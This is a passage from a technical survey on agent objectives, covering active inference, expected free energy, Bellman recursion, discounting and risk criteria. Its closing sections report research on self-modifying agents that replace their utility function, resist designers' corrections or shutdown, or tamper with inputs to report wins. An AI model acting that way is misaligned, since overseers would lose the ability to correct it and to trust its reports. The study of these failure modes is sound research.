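| High offer for certain | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Low offer for certain | −2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Even chance of the high offer or no offer | −1.75 | 0.69 | −1.06 |
| High offer with probability 0.88, otherwise the low offer | −0.49 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

The last prospect has the highest score, although it includes a 12% chance of the worse offer. An agent that maximised expected utility would take the certain high offer. This agent scores prospects by how closely they match its preferred distribution, and the certain high offer matches it less well than a prospect that occasionally gives the low offer. Only a perfect match scores zero. The effect is small when preferences are sharp. If all the utilities before normalisation were five times as large, the advantage of a perfectly matching prospect over the certain high offer would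 fall from 0.13 to less than 0.0001.

The entropy here is different from the entropy in softmax choice. A softmax agent with an entropy bonus gains from choosing at random, even if all its actions have the same result. The active inference agent gains from variety in the results, which it may pursue with a deterministic plan. In simulations by Friston and colleagues, the entropy term made the agent wait slightly longer before accepting an offer, because accepting rules out other outcomes. The delay was most noticeable when the two offers were equally good.

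Preferences expressed as log probabilities contain more information than von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose unit is arbitrary. Doubling the differences between log probabilities makes the agent less willing to give up expected utility for entropy. The designer therefore has to specify, on an absolute scale, how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

The scheme has no discount factor γ. In the offer game, an outcome far in the future still has a lower expected utility than the same outcome a few rounds away, because the offer may disappear in the meantime. Any discounting comes only from the agent's model of the world. This is similar to interpreting γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, except that here the probability changes from round to round.

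### Inferring precision

Given the scores, the agent believes it will follow the k-th sequence with probability proportional to exp(ωQₖ). This is a softmax over action sequences, with the precision ω in place of the inverse temperature β. A modeller usually sets β or estimates it from behaviour, whereas in active inference the agent infers ω along with the other unknowns.

Before considering its options, the agent has a gamma distribution over ω with shape 8 and rate 1. The density is proportional to ω⁷ exp(−ω), and its mean is 8. In general, a gamma distribution with shape 8 and rate b has a mean of 8/b. To keep the inference simple, the agent treats its beliefs about ω and about its future actions as independent. The standard method for such approximations then finds the new belief about ω by adding the logarithms of the two probabilities and averaging over the action sequences. The terms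 that contain ω are

7 log ω − ω + ω E[Q] = 7 log ω − (1 − E[Q]) ω

where E[Q] is the average score, weighted by how probable each sequence is. This is the logarithm of another gamma density, with shape 8 and rate 1 − E[Q]. The expected precision is therefore

ω = 8 / (1 − E[Q])

The average score depends on ω because ω affects the probabilities of the sequences, so the agent alternates between updating the two until they stop changing.

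Suppose the agent has two sequences with scores of −0.1 and −2. Starting from ω = 8, it is almost certain to follow the first, so the average score is −0.1 and ω becomes 8/1.1, or about 7.3. If the scores are −2 and −2.2 instead, the agent starts by giving the first sequence a probability of 0.83. The average score is then −2.03, which lowers ω to 2.64. At this precision, the first sequence has a probability of 0.63, and after another round or two ω settles at about 2.6.

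The second pair differs from the first in how good the options are and in how far apart their scores are. The middle row of the next table separates these two effects. It has the same score difference as the last row, but both options come close to the goal.

| Scores | ω | Probability of the better sequence | Same probability with β fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and −2 | 7.3 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
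| −0.1 and −0.3 | 7.0 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| −2 and −2.2 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Adding the same constant to every value changes the choice probabilities when ω is inferred, as the last two rows show, but not when β is fixed. The level of the scores matters because a score of zero means that the predicted outcomes match the preferred ones exactly. If every option scores far below zero, the agent can't reach its goal whatever it does. It then has little confidence in any prediction about its own behaviour, and its choices become more random. Its goal doesn't change, because C(s) stays the same.

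An agent that infers ω also responds less to higher stakes than one with a fixed β. Doubling the scores in the last row to −4 and −4.4 would raise the probability of the better sequence from 0.83 to 0.96 if β is fixed at 8, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 if ω is inferred, because the lower scores reduce ω to about 1.6.

In the simulated offer game, ω declined slowly while the agent waited and rose sharply when the high offer arrived. In another run, the low offer disappeared early and ω dropped. Friston and colleagues suggest that dopamine signals ω.

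They also describe the inferred precision as the unique Bayes-optimal one, but the update omits a term. Turning exp(ωQₖ) into a probability requires dividing it by the sum over all sequences, which also depends on ω. With the sum included, thinking about the options would give the agent no evidence about ω, because it has not yet observed which sequence it will follow. Exact inference would therefore leave the mean at 8, whatever the scores. The link between good prospects and high precision is an assumption of the model, not a consequence of Bayes' rule, though it may still describe people well. The modeller is also free to choose the shape, the rate and the sharpness of the preferences.

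Precision also affects perception. When the agent is unsure which state it is in, the scheme multiplies the probability of each state by the exponential of ω times the average score available from that state. If the evidence is evenly balanced between two states with average scores of −0.5 and −1, the agent gives the first a probability of 0.73 at ω = 2. Friston and colleagues call this an optimism bias and compare it with optimism in people. An optimal controller for a partially observable problem updates its beliefs using only the observations and transition probabilities, so its goals do not affect its beliefs about the state.

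### Expected free energy and the search for information

The 2013 score considers only the final state and does not reward finding out which state the agent is in. Later versions of active inference use expected free energy, written G, and prefer sequences for which it is low. Da Costa and colleagues define it for a partially observable problem as the sum of two terms:

Gₖ = KL( q(s | k) ‖ C(s) ) + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

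Here s stands for all future states, q(s | k) is the agent's prediction of them under the k-th sequence, and H is entropy. The first term, called risk, is the divergence of predicted from preferred states. The second, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. When the agent can see the state directly, ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk.

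The information-seeking part is easier to see if preferences apply to observations instead of states. Expanding the divergence and rearranging gives

Gₖ = −E[ log C(o) ] − ( H( q(o | k) ) − E[ H( P(o | s) ) ] )

The first term is expected utility with its sign reversed. The quantity in the outer brackets is the information gain, the average amount by which the observation will change the agent's belief about the hidden state, measured by KL divergence.

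Suppose an agent can observe heads, tails or nothing, and prefers them equally. It can lift a cup to see a coin that has already landed, watch a fresh toss, or close its eyes, so all three options have the same expected utility. Lifting the cup has an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69, because it reveals a hidden state, which is how the coin landed. The fresh toss is just as unpredictable, but its outcome reveals no hidden state, so its information gain is zero. The agent therefore lifts the cup, and would give up to 0.69 in expected utility to do so.

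An optimal controller in a partially observable problem would give up reward to see the coin only if the information helped it earn reward later, as in the earlier two-box example. Expected free energy gives information a value of its own, in the same units as preferences.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested the effect in a T-shaped maze. The reward was in one of the two arms, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which one. Agents that minimised expected free energy visited the cue in all 200 runs and always found the reward. Two other inference-based planners, which had no term for information, never visited the cue and chose the right arm about half the time. This shows that the information term is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that it is necessary, because a controller that planned optimally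 over its beliefs would also visit the cue, purely for the reward.

When the agent doesn't know how its environment works, the formula includes further terms for learning the probabilities in its generative model, and the preferences can interfere with that learning. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four agents that had to find their way through a grid. The agents differed in how sharply they preferred the goal and whether they also had intermediate goals along the route. Those with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the state. A designer who replaces a reward function with a preference distribution still has to decide how much to specify, just as a programmer must decide whether to reward a chess program for captures.

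### Comparison with Bellman-optimal action

Since an active inference agent tries to match a distribution, it is not obvious that it will ever maximise reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove when it does. They convert a reward function R(s) into preferences by making C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)). Here β determines how sharp the preferences are, instead of how randomly the agent chooses. If the states are observable, the expected free energy of a sequence is then

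Gₖ = −β E[R] − H( q(s | k) ) + constant

where R is the total reward along the path. Dividing by β shows that the agent maximises E[R] plus 1/β times the entropy of its future states. As β grows without limit, the entropy only matters for breaking ties between sequences with the same expected reward.

The proofs assume a finite problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and its inference is exact. The standard scheme gives every action sequence a probability proportional to exp(−Gₖ), sums the probabilities of the sequences that start with each action, and takes the action with the largest sum. Under these assumptions and in the limit of large β, it chooses a Bellman-optimal action when only one step remains.

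With more steps, this can fail, because a fixed sequence of actions can't respond to chance events. Suppose a traveller can stay at home, for a final reward of 0.7, or take a ferry. The ferry lands north or south of a village with equal probability, and the traveller then walks north or south. Reaching the village gives a reward of 1, and walking the wrong way gives 0.

| Plan | Expected reward |
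|---|---|
| Ferry, then walk north | 0.5 |
| Ferry, then walk south | 0.5 |
| Stay at home, whatever the second action | 0.7 |
| Ferry, then walk towards the village | 1 |

The last row is a policy, not an action sequence, so the standard scheme doesn't consider it. The two ferry sequences contribute 4 exp(0.5β) to the sum. One factor of 2 comes from their entropy and the other from there being two of them. The two sequences that start at home contribute 2 exp(0.7β). When β is above about 3.5, this second contribution is larger and the agent stays at home. Planning again after every step wouldn't help, because the agent would never board the ferry. Below about 3.5 it takes the ferry, but only because its preferences are vague enough for the entropy to matter.

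The recursive scheme, called sophisticated inference, solves this problem by assuming that the agent will act well in whichever state it reaches. With observable states, the expected free energy of an action is

G(s, a) = KL( P(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′) ) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) minₐ′ G(s′, a′)

At the last step, only the first term remains. The traveller plans backward from there, finds that it can reach the village from either landing place, and takes the ferry at every positive β. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of large β this scheme is Bellman-optimal for any finite number of steps, because it becomes backward induction. The result extends to partially observable problems if the agent's inference is exact. They note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximations to save computation, so its results depend on their accuracy.

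The Reactivity Maze, a test by Nuijten and colleagues, shows the difference in a noisy environment. An agent can visit a cue to learn which of two places is the goal, but it then ends up in a random location and has to adjust its next move. It can also settle for a safe option worth 0.33. Across 200 runs, the agent using sophisticated inference visited the cue every time and averaged 0.96 out of a possible 1. The agent using the standard scheme visited it in only 66% of runs and averaged 0.56, even though it replanned after each step. It undervalued the cue because its planning didn't account for being able to respond to what it learned.

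These results weaken the claim that active inference needs no value function. Like the Bellman optimality equation, the recursion for G contains an immediate cost, an average over next states and a choice of the best next action. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) makes the connection explicit by adding a discount factor γ and solving for G by value iteration over all combinations of observable states and beliefs, after rounding the beliefs to a finite grid. The computation this method requires grows linearly with depth, whereas that of a tree search grows exponentially.

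In one test, an agent had a limited supply of energy and two food sources in opposite corners of a grid. The agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. It spent most of its time near one source, where it could eat and keep track of whether food was available.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that discounting guarantees a unique solution, which is true if the agent always takes the best action, by the usual contraction argument. But discounting alone does not guarantee uniqueness in their softmax version, which averages G over the agent's own choices without adding an entropy bonus. This is the Boltzmann average, for which Asadi and Littman found two solutions in some problems.

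In the large-β limit used in Da Costa and colleagues' theorems, active inference also loses most of what makes it distinctive, because the agent no longer gives up any reward for variety or information. Reward maximisation is thus a special case of active inference, but at any finite β active inference can recommend different behaviour, such as accepting a small chance of the worse offer.

### Goals in the prior or in the likelihood

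Millidge and colleagues trace the differences between active inference and control as inference to where each puts the goal. Control as inference keeps the agent's model of the world accurate and puts the goal in the likelihood of success. Active inference changes the world model to include the goal, by giving preferred observations a high prior probability.

Whether preferences go into the prior or into the likelihood of observations matters more than whether the agent plans with policies or action sequences, because Millidge and colleagues derive both versions of both theories. When active inference uses policies, it includes a penalty for departing from a prior over actions, just as control as inference does. If the preferences go into the likelihood instead of the prior, the information gain disappears, and with suitable rewards the objective is exactly that of control as inference for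 a fully observed problem.

The two groups describe the remaining difference in opposite ways. Millidge and colleagues find an ambiguity term in control as inference that their formula for active inference lacks, while Da Costa and colleagues say that active inference minimises ambiguity and control as inference does not. Part of the disagreement comes from how they divide the formulas. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so an agent that seeks information also avoids ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues also use the usual form of control as inference for their comparison, in which the agent can see the state, whereas Millidge and colleagues extend control as inference to hidden states.

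When all the options in the coin example have equal reward, the two theories lead to different rankings. An agent using control as inference with hidden states ranks the fresh toss last because its outcome is ambiguous. It is indifferent between lifting the cup and closing its eyes because neither observation is ambiguous. An active inference agent prefers to lift the cup and is indifferent between the other two options.

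Millidge and colleagues also point out a drawback of putting goals into the model. Control as inference separates what the agent predicts from what it wants, and active inference makes this distinction less clear. An active inference agent still needs accurate predictions to plan. In the offer game, it may predict a 50% chance that waiting ends with the high offer, while its prior gives that outcome a probability of 78%. The agent must represent these two probabilities separately to compare them.

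The prior C(s) is an unusual kind of belief. A student who expects to fail an exam revises that belief if she does well in practice tests, but she still prefers to pass if the tests go badly. In the 2013 scheme, bad prospects lower ω without changing C(s), so C(s) behaves like the student's preference. It can be called a belief because it is a probability distribution in the agent's model, but it plays the role that a utility function plays in other models.

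### Whether expected free energy follows from free energy

If an agent minimises free energy, it may seem to follow that it should choose actions with low expected free energy. The names suggest this, but the mathematics does not require it. After the agent acts and observes o, it will update its belief to q(s | o). Its free energy will then be

E[ log q(s | o) − log P(o, s) ]

With exact inference, the free energy equals the surprise of the observation, −log C(o). Its average over possible observations is −E[log C(o)], so an agent that minimises its expected future free energy maximises expected utility and places no value on information for its own sake.

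The first term of expected free energy uses the belief from before the observation, q(s | k), instead of the belief after it, q(s | o). The two averages differ by exactly the information gain. The agent's curiosity therefore comes from averaging over observations it has not made while leaving its beliefs about the state unchanged. Minimising future surprise is not a reason to want a curious agent, though there may be other good reasons. Millidge and colleagues note that other objectives are consistent with active inference too.

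Active inference usually makes expected free energy part of the agent's prior, which Torresan and colleagues call one of the theory's "key moves". The agent believes beforehand that it will follow each action sequence with a probability proportional to exp(−Gₖ), where Gₖ is the sequence's expected free energy. Minimising ordinary free energy then gives probabilities proportional to exp(−Gₖ − Fₖ), where Fₖ is low if the sequence fits the observations so far. The agent's choices therefore follow from minimising free energy once it has this prior. However, one could replace Gₖ with any other score and derive the corresponding behaviour in the same way, so the argument doesn't explain why agents should have this prior.

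Nuijten and colleagues give a more detailed answer by adding three "epistemic priors" to the generative model, alongside the preferences. The first makes an action sequence more probable if it leads to a wide variety of states, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations from which the agent can learn how its environment works. With these priors, the ordinary free energy of the whole plan equals the average of G plus a penalty for changing beliefs. Perception and planning then minimise the same quantity, with no special procedure for choosing actions.

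This proves that expected free energy is compatible with free energy minimisation. It does not show that every agent that minimises free energy will seek information, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the three priors to produce the terms of G. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still inferring, whereas a prior is normally set before inference.

How much the epistemic priors help depends on the task. In the Reactivity Maze, the new method earned the full reward of 1 in every run, slightly more than sophisticated inference. In a larger task, an agent that sees only the nearest squares has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The method succeeded in 89% of runs, and so did a version that lacked the epistemic priors but still corrected for wrongly assuming that chance events will turn out well. A version without the priors or the correction succeeded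 in 4%. The agent in this task comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it gains little from seeking information for its own sake.

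## Which goals have a recursive value?

Each recursion described so far, including the one for expected free energy, sums up everything after the next step in a single number. Such a number exists only for some goals. Someone who wants variety at meals, for example, can't put a value on a pasta dinner without knowing what lunch was.

The Markov Reward Theorem gives axioms under which preferences have a recursive value. Rosas and colleagues start instead from the parts of the calculation of that value, and their conditions also cover agents that do not maximise an expected total.

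### Three conditions

A decision problem can be described by three parts: the probability of each trajectory under a policy, a return that scores each trajectory, and an aggregation rule that turns the uncertain score into one number. The usual aggregation rule is the expected value, but an agent could also use the worst case. In general, evaluating a policy requires going through all its possible trajectories. The policy's value can be computed recursively if each part meets a certain condition.

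- **Dynamics.** A summary of the history, together with the action, determines the probabilities of the next state.
- **Return.** The score of a trajectory combines a score for the next step with a score for the rest. The step's score may depend on the past, but only through a summary.
- **Aggregation.** The agent gets the same number whether it aggregates over all trajectories at once or in two stages, first over what might follow each next state and then over the next states. It can also set a known amount aside, so that the aggregate of u + Y, where only Y is uncertain, is u plus the aggregate of Y.

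The agent must be able to update both summaries from their old values, the action and the new state. The two summaries together form the state on which value depends.

In an ordinary MDP, the present state serves as the summary. Write F for the aggregation rule, r for the first reward and G′ for the return from the next state s′. The return condition splits off the first reward, and the aggregation condition then allows two further steps:

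V(s) = F[ r + γG′ ]

V(s) = F[ F[ r + γG′ | s′ ] ]

V(s) = F[ r + F[ γG′ | s′ ] ]

By the dynamics condition, the inner term depends only on s′. If F is the expected value, γ factors out, so the inner term is γV(s′) and the last line is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Other aggregation rules may not let γ factor out, which causes problems when an agent both discounts and avoids risk.

The optimality equation also requires that the aggregate never falls when some outcomes rise and none fall. Otherwise a better continuation could make the whole plan worse.

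The conditions must also be compatible with each other. Suppose a hiker cares only about the highest point she reaches. Her score decomposes step by step, because it is the higher of the next point and the highest point after that. She is now at 500 metres, and the rest of the walk will reach either 0 or 1,000 metres with equal probability. The expected highest point is 750 metres. But if she first averages the rest of the walk to 500 and then compares it with her present height, she gets only 500. The recursion therefore fails for the expected value of this return, but it works for the worst case, where both calculations give 500.

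### Adding a record to the state

An agent can always satisfy the dynamics condition by using its entire history as the state. But with two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there are more than a trillion histories of 20 steps, and a recursion over them saves almost no computation. The recursion is useful when a small summary of the history can serve as the state. If a ferry stops running in the evening, the summary must include the time as well as the agent's location. If the agent can't see where it is, the summary must contain a belief about its location.

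Goals can require memory even when the dynamics do not. Suppose a courier starts in a town square and has to visit the post office and the bank, in either order. Each is one step from the square, and the only route between them goes through the square. Arriving at the bank completes the task only if the courier has already been to the post office, so location alone does not satisfy the return condition.

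Rewarding each arrival at the bank or the post office does not ensure that the agent visits both. Going twice to the place with the higher reward, or to either one if the rewards are equal, earns at least as much as visiting both places.

Adding a record of which places the courier has visited solves this problem. The courier can update the record at each step from the old record and the new location. A reward of 1 for completing the record then expresses the goal exactly. The table gives the action values in the square with γ = 0.9, assuming the task ends once the courier has visited both places.

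| Record | Go to the post office | Go to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither visited | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Post office visited | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Bank visited | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The best action in the square differs from row to row, so no fixed choice based on location alone completes the task. The reward machines mentioned earlier work this way, and Rosas and colleagues classify them as a repair of the return condition.

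A record of this kind leaves the goal unchanged but makes the problem larger. A record of which of 20 places the courier has visited has about a million possible values. For some goals, no finite record is enough. To visit the bank exactly as often as the post office over an unlimited period, the courier needs a counter that can grow without limit.

### Discounting by delay

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) treats separately two properties that a constant discount factor combines. Discounting is multiplicative if the weight from day 0 to day 12 equals the weight from day 0 to day 10 times the weight from day 10 to day 12. It is time-homogeneous if the weight depends only on the delay and not on the date. Let d(n) be the weight for a delay of n days. If both properties hold, d(n + m) = d(n) d(m), so d(n) = d(1)ⁿ, where d(1) is the discount factor γ.

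People often do not discount exponentially, according to research that Ko and Huh cite. A common alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay in days). This weighting is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, so an agent's preferences can reverse as time passes. On day 0, for example, the agent prefers a reward of 15 on day 12 to a reward of 10 on day 10, but on day 10 it prefers the 10.

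| Day of judgement | 10 on day 10, hyperbolic | 15 on day 12, hyperbolic | 10 on day 10, γ = 0.9 | 15 on day 12, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

Until day 7, the agent with hyperbolic weights prefers to wait for the 15. After that it prefers the 10, although it has learned nothing new. With γ = 0.9, the 15 is worth 1.215 times as much as the 10 on every day, so the preference never reverses. An agent with γ below about 0.82 would prefer the 10 on every day.

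The reversal breaks the recursion. On day 10, the later reward is worth 5. Multiplying this by 1/11, the weight for a delay of ten days, gives 0.45, but the reward is worth 1.15 on day 0. So the agent can't use a single number for "value on day 10" both to choose on day 10 and to plan on day 0.

### Naive, committed and sophisticated planners

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1955. He described three ways such an agent might plan, now usually called naive, committed and sophisticated. These plans lead to different results if the agent can also take a reward of 1 on day 0 and give up the later choice.

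A naive planner assumes that it will stick to its present plan. On day 0 it values the immediate reward at 1 and the day 12 reward at 1.15, so it decides to wait. On day 10 it changes its mind and takes the 10, which it had valued on day 0 at only 0.91, less than the immediate reward it turned down.

A committed planner binds itself, for instance by putting the money in an account that it can't open before day 12, and receives the 15. A sophisticated planner has no such account but predicts what it will do on day 10, so it compares 1 with 0.91 and takes the 1. It would give up as much as 0.15 on day 0 to use such an account, while the naive planner would see no reason to pay.

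The committed planner's goal does have a recursive value. The planner always counts delays from day 0, so a reward on day t has weight 1/(1 + t), which depends only on the date. The agent's state must therefore include the date, and the discount factor from day t to the next day is (1 + t)/(2 + t), which is ½ on day 0 and 11/12 on day 10. On day 10, the later reward is worth 15 × 11/13, or about 12.7, so the agent keeps waiting. Hyperbolic weights are compatible with a recursive value if the agent counts delays from a fixed date, and the conflict comes from restarting the count each day.

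Sophisticated planning also works backwards from the end, but the agent has to keep track of the dates of its future rewards, because each day it will weight them differently. The resulting plan is an equilibrium, meaning that the agent would not gain on any day by changing only that day's choice, given what it will do later. But another plan might be better from every day's standpoint.

Ko and Huh look for such equilibria without a value function. Their method simulates the future from each decision date using that date's weights, estimates how a small change in the state would affect the total, and uses this estimate to choose an action. They report that it was more accurate and stable than value-based methods in tests with hyperbolic and survival-based discounting. An agent can therefore plan without the recursion, but it has to run new simulations wherever it needs an accurate decision.

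### Building the recursion into the goal

One can also guarantee a recursion by using it to define the goal. Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, replace γV with a function of V that need not be proportional to V. For example, an agent might discount gains and losses at different rates, a pattern they say some empirical studies have found. They prove that, under certain conditions, a Bellman equation still holds and the agent has an optimal policy that is the same at every date.

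The order of averaging and discounting matters when gains and losses are discounted at different rates. Suppose each step multiplies gains by 0.9 and losses by 0.5, and in two steps the agent will receive 10 or −10 with equal probability. If it discounts each outcome back to the present before averaging, the gain becomes 8.1 and the loss −2.5, for an average of 2.8. If it averages at every step, the prospect is worth (9 − 5)/2 = 2 one step before the outcome and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 now. Bäuerle and colleagues average at every step, and they report that averaging only at the end leads to optimal policies that depend on the history.

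The step-by-step agent cares about when it learns what its rewards will be, as well as what they are and when they arrive. If it could learn one step earlier whether it will gain or lose, it would value the prospect at 2.8 instead of 1.8, even if it could do nothing with the information. A designer who wanted the agent to care only about what it receives would therefore have changed the goal to get a recursive value.

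### Which attitudes to risk allow a recursion

An agent may also care about more than the average of its total reward. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023), the question is which criteria dynamic programming can optimise exactly when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. Among criteria that change continuously with the distribution of the total R, only two kinds qualify, apart from other ways of writing the same ranking. These are the expected value and the exponential utility

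U(R) = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λR) ]

The parameter λ sets the agent's attitude to risk. As λ approaches 0, U approaches the expected value. At λ = −0.2, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 2.83, so the agent would rather have 4 for certain. At λ = 0.2, the same gamble is worth 7.17.

Exponential utility meets the aggregation condition. A known reward r multiplies the exponential by exp(λr), and the logarithm turns this factor back into r, so U(r + Y) = r + U(Y). The optimality equation becomes

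V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λV(s′)) ]

This applies the formula for the soft value to chance events.

Most other criteria fail because they don't meet two requirements of planning backwards. An agent that plans this way selects the best action in each state without knowing how much reward it has already collected. Adding the same amount of reward to two options must therefore never reverse their ranking, which Marthe and colleagues call the translation property. The agent also ignores what would have happened in other states, so the criterion must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

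Given continuity, independence means that the agent maximises the expected value of some function f of the total. By the translation property, f(x + c) and f(x) must give the same ranking of all gambles, so they can differ only in their zero point and unit. The ratio of the slope of f at x + c to its slope at x therefore depends only on c. Only a constant or exponential slope has this property, so f is linear or exponential. Constant discounting is exponential for much the same reason, with delay in place of money.

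Exponential utility is a strong restriction on a goal, because it requires the agent to treat a given bet the same way when it is nearly bankrupt as when it has a million dollars.

### Tracking accumulated reward

Suppose an agent needs a total of at least 10 and has one choice left, between 4 for certain and a 30% chance of 10. It should gamble if it has collected nothing so far, and take the 4 if it already has 6. This goal violates the translation property, but including the running total in the state restores the recursion. The agent then gets a reward of 1 at the end if the total is at least 10, and no other reward. The same approach works for the expected value of any function of the total.

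Criteria that violate independence, such as conditional value at risk (the average over the worst fixed share of outcomes), are harder to repair. For example, suppose an agent cares about the average of the worst half of its outcomes. A coin toss decides whether it receives 20 or must choose between 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10.

| When the agent judges | 4 for certain | Even chance of 0 or 10 |
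|---|---|---|
| Before the coin toss | 4 | 5 |
| After the coin toss has gone against it | 4 | 0 |

Before the toss, the worst half of cases are those in which the agent loses the toss, so the gamble contributes its average of 5. Once the agent has lost, the worst half of the gamble is the 0. The agent therefore plans to gamble but takes the 4 when the time comes, like the naive planner on day 10, although it does not discount.

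Accumulated reward can also help here if the agent sets a target in advance. The average of the worst half equals the highest value, over all targets b, of b minus twice the expected shortfall below b. Once b is fixed, the shortfall depends only on the final total, so the agent can plan backwards with the total so far in its state. At b = 10, the certain 4 has a shortfall of 6 and the gamble an expected shortfall of 5, so the agent gambles as planned. It repeats the calculation for other targets and chooses the best one before the toss. In effect this makes it a committed planner, because it then keeps that target. Marthe and colleagues note that algorithms with accumulated reward in the state need much more computation, because the total can take a continuous range of values.

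Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole distribution of the return in every state, not just its average. Marthe and colleagues prove that this extra information does not enlarge the set of criteria that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. In the coin example, the agent already knows the full distribution of both options after losing, but at that point it has no reason to count the 20 it might have received.

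An agent can compute more statistics of the return when the policy is fixed and it only needs to evaluate that policy. For example, it can compute the variance recursively if it also tracks the mean. For other statistics, it can approximate the distribution of the return with a limited number of equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues proved that the resulting error grows at most with the square of the number of steps, and observed this growth in a test with a chain of 70 states.

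### Combining risk and discounting

Discounting complicates exponential utility, because γ no longer comes out in front of the aggregate. Writing the risk parameter as a subscript,

U_λ(r + γY) = r + γ U_λγ(Y)

The agent must evaluate the next step with the parameter λγ, the step after that with λγ², and so on. With λ = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, the parameter shrinks to −0.07 after ten steps, so the agent becomes almost risk-neutral. A recursion still exists, but it has to keep track of the time step as well as the state, and the best action in a state can change over time.

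Keeping λ fixed at every step would remove the need for the clock. The equation would still be recursive, but as with non-linear discounting, it would describe a slightly different goal, because its solution would no longer be the exponential utility of the discounted total. At λ = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, for example, an even chance of 0 or 10 one step from now would be worth 2.55 instead of 2.70.

### Agents that can change their own goals

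So far, the agent's later choices could conflict with its earlier plans, but its reward function stayed the same. An agent that can edit its own program might change its reward function too. The definition of value then has to specify which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to follow.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three definitions. In their model, each action consists of a move in the world and the choice of a utility function or policy for the next step. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, u′ and π′ the ones it selects for the next step, and h the history after the present step. The action values are

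- Hedonistic: Q = E[ u′(h) + γV(h) ], where the utility function in force at each later step scores that step
- Ignorant: Q = E[ u(h) + γV(h) ], where u scores all later steps and the agent assumes it will keep following π
- Realistic: Q = E[ u(h) + γV(h) ], where u scores all later steps and the agent assumes it will follow π′

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and that an agent with the new utility function would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by the original one.

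| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. After the change, it might care only about staying switched on to enjoy its high utility. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well however it changes its program, so it has no wish to change but might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts one more good move followed by careless ones, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 by its present standard.

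Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy changes only into policies that are optimal by its original utility function. Switching to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation would lower its expected utility, so an optimal policy would not make that switch. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of the result, in which an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function or its discounting.

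The conclusion about discounting depends on γ being constant. An ignorant agent resembles Strotz's naive planner, since both expect to keep following their present policy, and a realistic agent resembles his sophisticated planner. With hyperbolic weights, a realistic agent that could edit its program on day 0 would make its later self keep counting delays from day 0 and collect the reward of 15 on day 12.

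Preserving a goal is not always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its utility function from experience may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges future outcomes by its present utility function. The theorem also does not settle whether the agent will tamper with its inputs. The chess agent would keep its utility function but might alter the chess program to make it report wins.

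### Small errors in a self-modifying agent

The theorem assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allow each choice to fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. In the worst case, the value that the agent loses from step t onwards, compared with what it could still attain, is

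min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 it has reached 10, which is all the reward the agent could have earned. Discounting causes this growth, and a lower γ makes it faster. A modification that will ruin the agent's behaviour 66 steps from now lowers the agent's value today by less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of this size may accept it.

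Other errors do not build up like this. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 at γ = 0.9, however long it runs. The loss from errors in its beliefs or discount factor also has a limit that does not increase with time. Such an agent sees no advantage in changing its utility function, so its error stays the same size. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it.

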